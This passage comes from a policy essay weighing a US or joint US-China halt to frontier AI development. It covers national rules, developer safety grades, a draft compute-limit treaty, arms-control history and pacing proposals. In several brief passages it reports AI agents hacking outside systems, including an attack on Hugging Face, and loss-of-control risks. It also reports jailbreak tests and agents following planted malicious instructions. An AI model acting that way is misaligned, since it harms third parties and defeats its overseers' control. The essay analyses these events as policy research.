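The law professor Wen Yuheng said on state television that the framework isn't compulsory, but that regulators can use it as a standard when they judge a company (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The framework may carry more weight in China than voluntary guidance would in the United States, because a Chinese company has few ways to resist a regulator who is unhappy with it.

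Chinese regulators also have trouble with testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at the internet regulator's technical centre, admits that China still lacks routine expert testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. The authorities have been building a safety benchmark for large models since July, but the concerns Chen mentions in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) are data leaks and made-up answers.

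AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a machine-written digest of press reports, describes planned standards that would cover AI from development to use and address the possibility of AI escaping human control. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would probably have to follow them. The government has not released a text or announced a date. If the standards are compulsory and cover internal development, they would close the biggest gap in the Chinese rules.

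### American law

The United States has no general federal statute on AI either. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 aims to promote innovation and reduce "burdensome regulation", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). But it also led to a government testing scheme, which officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. Companies can submit an advanced model up to 30 days before its release, but they don't have to (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026).

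The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which promises "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with only a vague reference to future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The White House has been considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until the accord has legal force, a company that breaks its promise faces little more than embarrassment.

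The binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cases where a model escapes its developer's control. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the dangers from models they use only internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. They may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic dangers.

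No Chinese rule in force does this much about the risks that a halt is supposed to prevent. But SB 53 lets each company decide what its plan says, and no official has to approve a model before its release. A company could write a weak plan and follow it without breaking the law. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company like OpenAI, which Basu reports was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September.

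New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Congress could override both state laws. The White House has proposed a national policy framework that would do this without creating a new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026), though Congress hasn't enacted it. Some people who want strong rules also want Congress to take over from the states. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that a technology so central to national security and foreign relations needs decisive federal action. The danger is that Congress will remove the state rules without replacing them with anything comparable. It would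 then be hard to say that China regulates catastrophic AI risks less than the United States does.

| Rule | Binding in December 2026? | Controls political content? | Addresses catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: registration and Interim Measures | yes, for public services | yes, extensively | no |
| China: labelling rules | yes | no, but they make content easier to trace | no |
| China: Cybersecurity Law's AI article | yes, but with no specific duty for developers | no | only as general risk monitoring |
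| China: Framework 3.0 | no | partly | yes |
| US: SB 53 (California) | yes, for large developers | no | yes |
| US: RAISE Act (New York) | from January 2027 | no | yes |
| US: federal testing scheme | no | no | partly |
| US: White House Accord | no | no | partly |

### What developers do in practice

A developer's safety practices can be better or worse than the law requires. The best-known comparison of these practices is the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies for the Future of Life Institute. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored in the D range, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. No company scored above a D on preparing for existential risks.

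The gap between the top three companies and everyone else was therefore wider than the gap between xAI or Meta and the Chinese developers. The index also rewards companies for publishing, and American companies publish more. Anthropic's complaint that few Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations has the same limitation, because a laboratory may run tests without publishing the results. Unpublished tests are still a reason for concern, because outsiders can't check them.

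In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models and several American ones directly, rather than relying on what the companies publish. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

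The difference between 94% and 8% is too large for biased test selection to explain, and anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the experiment. The Commerce Department did have a motive to choose tests that favored American AI, because it wants American AI to win. A better objection is that these tests measure misuse. A model that refuses to help a criminal may still pursue goals of its own, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on American models at the company that shared the top grade.

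Chinese work on AI safety has been growing. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025. The framework sets "red lines" that a model should never cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control. Concordia also counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, though, and their papers improve safety only if developers use them.

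### Moonshot's missing hacking lessons

Moonshot provided an unusually clear example of a Chinese developer sacrificing some capability for safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

This kind of safeguard suits an open-weight model. A user who has the weights can train away a model's refusal to help attack computers, but teaching the model material it never learned takes more data and skill. The model failed 19% of the tasks, instead of the 9.5% it would have failed without the filter.

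But Kimi's predecessor had scored only 33%. Without the filter, the new model would have gained 57.5 points, and the filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the hacking ability presumably came from general skill at writing and understanding code, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product. Because the weights are public, anyone can now run a model far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

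None of the binding Chinese rules described above required Moonshot to do any of this. I find it mildly encouraging that a company racing to catch up would give up part of its score. The case also suggests that a careful developer can achieve little by filtering data if it keeps making the model more capable and then gives it away.

### Less regulated builders outside China

If the worry is really about regulation, some builders have fewer rules to follow than Chinese companies do.

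Advanced AI could also be developed outside the United States and China. The European Union regulates powerful general models more strictly than either, but Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and a government eager for investment could offer researchers even more freedom. Such a country would still need an enormous number of advanced chips. Most of these are American designs, so the United States could slow a newcomer by refusing to sell them, as it has tried to do with China.

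If only Anthropic stopped, the nearest alternative builder would be another American company. Anthropic's customers and some of its staff could move to xAI or Meta, which had worse safety grades. SB 53 also applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded start-up with no product could train a frontier model without publishing a safety plan. A halt binding all American companies would avoid this problem. The reply that China would build it instead is therefore weaker against a national halt than the reply that another American company would build it is against one company stopping alone.

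Large companies aren't reliably careful either. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the Accord was signed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Users of open-weight models are the least regulated of all. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that its developer can't repair every copy. It also points out that outsiders find it hard to inspect the safeguards of closed models. But removing the safeguards from an open model such as Kimi doesn't turn it into AGI, and making it much more capable would take vast amounts of compute. The greater risk from these users is that a criminal could cause a disaster with today's models. A halt to new training in any country wouldn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

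### The remaining case for worrying about China

In DMMF's Effective Altruism Forum thread, one commenter suggests that China might be a better steward of AI than the United States. Another asks whether anyone could make the opposite suggestion on a Chinese forum without fear. A third, who has taught at a Chinese university, replies that few subjects are forbidden and that AI risk isn't one of them.

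The third commenter seems to be right about AI risk in general, since a state committee now publishes warnings about it. But scrutiny requires people to criticise particular projects, and some of those may belong to the state. In the United States, former employees talk to newspapers, nonprofits sue, and METR has examined internal evidence at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though Anthropic kept much of it from the public. Chinese developers don't appear to have given any independent evaluator similar access. If DeepSeek's agents had broken into another company's computers in July, the rest of the world might not have heard about it.

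Publishing model weights makes up for some of this. A foreign researcher can examine Kimi's weights without asking Moonshot, but can't do that with Claude's. However, the most dangerous period may come before release, while a company is using a new model internally, and researchers can learn little about that period from published weights.

Another commenter in the thread thinks Chinese promises of restraint meant little, because China was so far behind that it gave up nothing by making them. That suspicion was reasonable, and it is becoming possible to test now that Chinese models are only months behind and caution requires sacrifices. The evidence so far is mixed. Moonshot gave up some performance, but the government still puts innovation first and hasn't turned its warnings about loss of control into law.

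The Chinese state's power over companies could make AI there either safer or more dangerous. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The government could probably halt an AI laboratory just as abruptly, without a new law or a court ruling. It could also order the laboratory to hand over its best model, work faster, or keep an accident secret. American presidents have some of these powers, but companies can and often do challenge their use in court.

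The strongest objection is that rules for companies don't cover the state's own use of AI. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in effect since the summer of 2026, forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. A more capable model would presumably make enforcement cheaper and more thorough.

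An American halt wouldn't necessarily deprive Chinese agencies of American AI, though. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) says that in September Anthropic disclosed it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that had been using Claude. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, they would still have to catch customers like that.

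### How much more dangerous is a Chinese developer?

Surveillance in China supports the fear of dominance, and would support it just as strongly if China had the strictest AI safety laws in the world. The claim that AI would be in less regulated hands in China is meant to support a different fear, that a careless developer would lose control of it. On that risk, the evidence shows a modest difference between the two countries and a large one between companies.

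Section 5's calculation can account for this. Suppose that the three American companies with the best safety grades would each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if they built AGI, and that every other developer in either country would carry 20%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and probably make the top three look safer than they are. If one of those three is sure to be the American winner, a unilateral halt is safer when q is below 60%, as before. If the American winner is as likely to come from the rest of the American industry as from the top three, the average American risk is 15%, and the threshold rises to 80%.

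No American regulator can yet stop a company from training or releasing a model on the grounds that the model might escape control. Someone who argues that China would build advanced AI instead therefore can't rely on American regulation, and has to say which American company they expect to build it first and why they trust that company.

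## Could the United States and China stop together?

Many supporters of a halt say they never proposed that the United States stop alone, so the China reply doesn't apply to their proposal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Scott Alexander imagines a supporter who wants to negotiate a mutual, enforceable pause with China, and an opponent who keeps replying that it would be mad to pause alone. Alexander then quotes three real supporters. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the area, mainly wants an international treaty that China would also have to sign. Yudkowsky writes that the goal isn't for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, wants the companies to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

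Alexander says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and he challenges opponents to name someone who does. He seems to be right about most of the movement, but four nonprofits are an exception, since their November lawsuit would stop only American companies.

The reply that China would build it instead doesn't work against a joint halt. Opponents could still object that China wouldn't agree, or that it would agree and then cheat. Alexander's supporter takes both objections seriously, and suggests that the two governments could start by preparing. They could agree on a red line that would start a pause and green lines for ending it, and have the monitoring ready in case a serious accident changed their minds.

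### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues describe a possible joint halt in which the United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council that other powerful states could join later. The halt would have to cover every country. They think that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries halted, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

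The main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone could do smaller runs without approval. The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so nobody could legally train even that model again, though people could go on using it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous.

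Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In training, an H100 performs very roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, though lower-precision arithmetic can halve that time. They could reach 10²² in about two weeks.

Developers can also improve AI by finding better methods, so the agreement would ban research that advances frontier AI or makes the monitoring easier to evade. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, sanctions and visa bans. The coalition could also "disrupt" dangerous projects if it had to, and that term is broad enough to cover the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

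The agreement could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They think it would also open some routes to authoritarian power, but fewer than the present course does. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and propose building up to the full agreement in stages.

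### What inspectors could find

Outsiders can already spot large data centres, but they can't count the chips inside with much accuracy. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, for example, is about four times the lower end. Satellites also can't show whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

Suppose a government wanted to do a secret training run of 10²⁶ calculations in three months. It would need about

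10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴ per second × 7.9 million seconds) ≈ 25,000 H100s.

The secret project's compute is about 1% of what ChinaTalk estimates China has, and the uncertainty in that estimate is 120 times the project's compute. Estimates made from outside can't rule out cheating on this scale, so someone would have to count the compute on site.

New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them. Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, tip-offs and surprise inspections. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace because their owners already have practice hiding them.

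Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips, but these need more development, so at first inspectors would need continuing physical access. It's hard to imagine either government welcoming the other's inspectors into a data centre that its armed forces use.

Inspections could still be useful even if they missed some violations. If a secret project takes two years and has a 5% chance of discovery each month, its chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. A joint halt can also be safer than a race without being cheat-proof. With the figures from Section 5's first example, it is safer as long as the chance that somebody cheats and succeeds is below 60%, or below 30% if secrecy makes the cheat's AGI twice as dangerous.

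### Better methods wear the limits away

Limits on compute weaken as training methods become more efficient, and by the estimate in Section 6, efficiency grows about sixfold a year. The table shows how long it would take for a legal training run of 10²⁴ to match what a run of 10²⁶ produces when the agreement starts.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ does the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
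| 6-fold | 2.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 11 |
| 1.2-fold | 25 |

The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but not for long at the present pace. After 2.6 years it would have to be 10²², which 16 unmonitored H100s can reach in two weeks. Dangerous training would then fit inside the clusters that the agreement leaves alone. For a halt to last decades, the ban on research has to work, and inspectors would find it much easier to count chips than to find out what mathematicians are thinking about. (Researchers do need chips to test most of their ideas, so the limits on chips would slow research down as well.)

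The agreement also assumes that using existing models is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues finished their draft in November 2025 and wanted to halt development before AI could automate AI research. By August 2026, as Section 3 described, Anthropic privately estimated that AI was making its research nearly twice as fast. If today's models can do that, inspectors have to check both that chips are running an old model rather than training a new one and that the old model isn't being used to develop better training methods.

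### Would both governments want it?

Alexander's supporter argues that China has a stronger incentive to pause because it is losing the race. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place.

These claims are compatible, because a follower gains from stopping the leader but gains little from a deal that preserves the gap. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would do some of each. It would put the same limit on new training in both countries, which is why they count the loss of the American lead as a drawback. But American companies could keep running the best existing models, on many more chips than China has. American officials could therefore see the agreement as surrendering their lead, and Chinese officials could see it as making that lead permanent.

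Overconfidence makes agreement harder. Suppose American leaders think they have a 70% chance of winning the race, while Chinese leaders think their own chance is 50%. At least one side must be overestimating its chances, because they add up to 120%. If the race is safe and the winner takes everything, no division of the benefits can give each side as much as it expects to win.

If both sides believe the race has a probability p of destroying everything, and that a halt would avoid this at no cost, there is room for a deal when

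(1 − p) × 120% ≤ 100%,

which means that p is at least about 17%. So a joint halt may depend on leaders coming to believe in a fairly high probability of catastrophe, even though nobody can give them a well-founded one.

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling, and to trade it for a mutual slowdown. The most obvious target is China's supply of compute. In the example, if throttling cut the Chinese leaders' estimate of their chances from 50% to 30%, that estimate and the Americans' 70% would add up to 100%, and a deal would be possible at any level of risk. But throttling might also raise the Americans' estimate to 90%, which would bring the total back to 120%.

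A threat of this kind works only if the United States would hold back in return for a deal. Three days before Trump and Xi met in November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent defended the restrictions and said American laboratories had to keep their lead. If China expects the restrictions whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to avoid them.

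The threat may also be weakening. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is still allowed to buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States has some time to use this leverage, but will have less of it once Chinese factories catch up.

### How the calls to slow down sounded in Beijing

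The Chinese government criticized the American companies' September appeals. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. Beijing also described the appeals as coming from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world, so China was unlikely to see it as a neutral proposal.

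Analysts in the state-run Global Times saw the appeals as a way to contain China (Section 5). Qi also quotes Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, who called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. Another trade researcher, Zhou Mi, said Americans assume other countries will treat them as they would treat others. But Zhou also said that no country can handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies need to coordinate.

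Two weeks after criticising the appeals, Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). This is consistent with the earlier criticism, because China had objected to a slowdown designed by its competitors. That objection does not show how China would respond to a deal it had helped to write.

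### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Their talks about AI guardrails in Beijing in May ended without a signed agreement (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, the two countries' trade negotiators held what China's commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

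When Xi visited Washington later that month, he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

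CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to agree on a definition of urgent safety concerns. Without one, an American official who learned of something like the July attack on Hugging Face might not know whether to call Beijing.

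The dialogue was supposed to meet again by November. When a reporter asked for a date on 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said to ask the responsible department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Since then, neither government appears to have announced that they took place.

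Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a definition of these guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeats that AI must stay under human control.

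According to Reuters, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. Xi and President Biden had made a similar but narrower commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither commitment would stop a company in either country from training a more capable model.

| What a halt needs | Scher and colleagues' draft | Publicly agreed by early December 2026 |
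|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | nothing above 10²⁴ calculations | none |
| Control of chips | a count of all chips, and monitoring of large clusters | none (the US restricts sales to China) |
| Limit on research | a ban on work towards superintelligence | none |
| Checking | inspectors with access to chips | an expected exchange of testing practices |
| Warning of trouble | interviews and whistleblowers | a channel for incidents, with no public threshold |

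The two governments are a very long way from a halt. Their dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Still, a government that wanted a joint halt would need a way to contact the other, and there was no agreed channel for that until September. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Missiles and inspectors

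The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other less than the United States and China do now, but they eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Inspectors watched much of the destruction and made visits at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Part of the SS-25 looked much like part of the SS-20 from outside, so the Americans X-rayed containers leaving the factory to check what was inside.

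Inspectors of AI chips would have a similar problem, because training a model and running one can look alike from outside a data center. Their job would be harder in one respect, because they would have to check more than once. An SS-25 stayed an SS-25 after it left the factory, but a chip can run a chatbot in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon.

The treaty also offers some support for Goldstein and Salib's approach. In 1979 NATO offered talks and threatened to put new American missiles in Europe if the talks failed. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out. It returned in 1985 and signed the treaty in 1987. The pressure may have helped, though the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had his own reasons to want a deal. The Americans also had to give up the missiles they had just deployed. The equivalent for AI would be Washington lifting some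 of its chip controls.

Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. A halt lasting decades would need inspections throughout.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear weapons under their arms treaties, so neither would have been helpless if the other had hidden a few missiles. A country that secretly built AGI might gain an advantage that nobody could reverse, so even a little cheating would be much more dangerous. China also has less experience with arms control agreements. It has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, though it does let international inspectors into its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

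### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The United States had nuclear weapons and thought it did not need biological ones. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

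Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which worked on weapons while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and outsiders could not inspect the site.

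The scale of the programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for 14 years. President Yeltsin admitted the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1992.

Some of the Soviets who were cheating thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in 1991 and found nothing. Inspections might have caught the Soviet Union and also removed one of its reasons to cheat. Such reassurance would help the United States and China if they are in the stag hunt described in Section 5, but not if they are in the prisoner's dilemma.

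An AI agreement would have to control both chips and research. Chips resemble missiles, because they come from a few factories and inspectors can count them. Research on better training methods is more like biology, since a small team can do it in an ordinary building and much of it has harmless uses. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, suggests that limits on this research would be hard to enforce, and the limits on chips can't last for decades without them. A hidden AI programme would probably be easier to catch than Biopreparat was, because its researchers would need chips for their experiments. But the same advances in method that weaken the training limit would also reduce the number of chips they need each year.

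## Is there a workable course between halting and racing?

A joint halt is a long way off, and a unilateral halt would leave Chinese developers free to carry on. Supporters of pacing agree with advocates of a halt that AI is improving faster than people can make it safe. They also agree with opponents who point to China that the United States shouldn't lose its lead. So they want the leading developers to slow down without stopping.

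Not everyone who proposes slowing AI development means a pace slower than today's. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, means a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). He expects AI that builds better AI to speed up progress enormously, and he wants to limit that acceleration. Someone who thinks the present pace is already reckless would not call this a slowdown.

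### From a letter to a plan

In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

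Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and their companies endorsed it. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the signatories included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording far too mild. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the bridge would close immediately.

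In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slowdown. Two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
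- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

On 30 November he followed this with an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026) summarises its five principles in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement, and models that crossed set capability thresholds could not be developed further without matching gains in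 safety.

The waiting period is the most original of the five. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. AI already does much of the work of building new models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, though people still chose most of the research directions.

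The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the clock to start only when the company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026) explains in *Dwarkesh on public model release* that Patel thinks letting a model build its successor is riskier than letting customers use it, so a company that is afraid to release a model shouldn't let it build the next one. His rule would give outsiders time to find faults, but it would also give Chinese developers an earlier chance to train on the new model's answers.

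### Why not a pause?

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

The first reason doesn't apply to a joint halt, because authoritarian states would stop too. In January Amodei had agreed that a pause by every competitor would be better for the world. His case against a joint halt must therefore depend on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that the work can be done safely. Supporters of a halt say that nobody yet has grounds for that confidence.

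Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would reverse the order. Lifland, who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The reply that China would build it instead has little force against this unilateral pause, because the pause would end before the United States lost its lead.

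### Limits on how capable AI may become

On the day Amodei's outline appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

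Limiting models' capabilities requires a way to measure them, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two models might predict text equally well even though one has also been trained to run long projects by itself. A limit based on perplexity would encourage companies to focus on that kind of training, called reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

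Even with a perfect measure of capability, someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. A strict judge would turn the limit into a halt, for the reason given in Section 4, and a lenient one would approve every model. Lifland worries about the same problem with Amodei's capability thresholds, and prefers to cap the share of compute that companies spend on AI research. That cap and a 60-day wait are cruder than a safety test, but an inspector can check compliance with both without knowing how dangerous the model is.

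### How much of a lead can a country spend?

Any slowdown that China doesn't join uses up some of the American lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to Amodei's plan on these grounds. *America First* asks whether the lead might be big enough for the United States to slow down alone, since it needs China's cooperation only if China would otherwise overtake it.

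Suppose the leader is 12 months from AGI at its present pace, and a rival moving at the same pace is 12 months behind. The rival will finish in 24 months, so the leader can delay by up to 12 months and still finish first. It could stop for a year, or work at half speed for two.

More generally, if AGI is X months away, the lead is L months, and the rival moves at v times the leader's present pace, the longest affordable delay is

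(X + L)/v − X.

The table gives the results in months when X is 12.

| Rival's speed | 12-month lead | 6-month lead | 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 24 | 18 |

If AGI is one year away and a rival speeds up by a quarter, the time the leader can delay without being overtaken falls from 12 months to about 7. If AGI is two years away, it falls to less than 5, because the faster rival has longer to gain ground.

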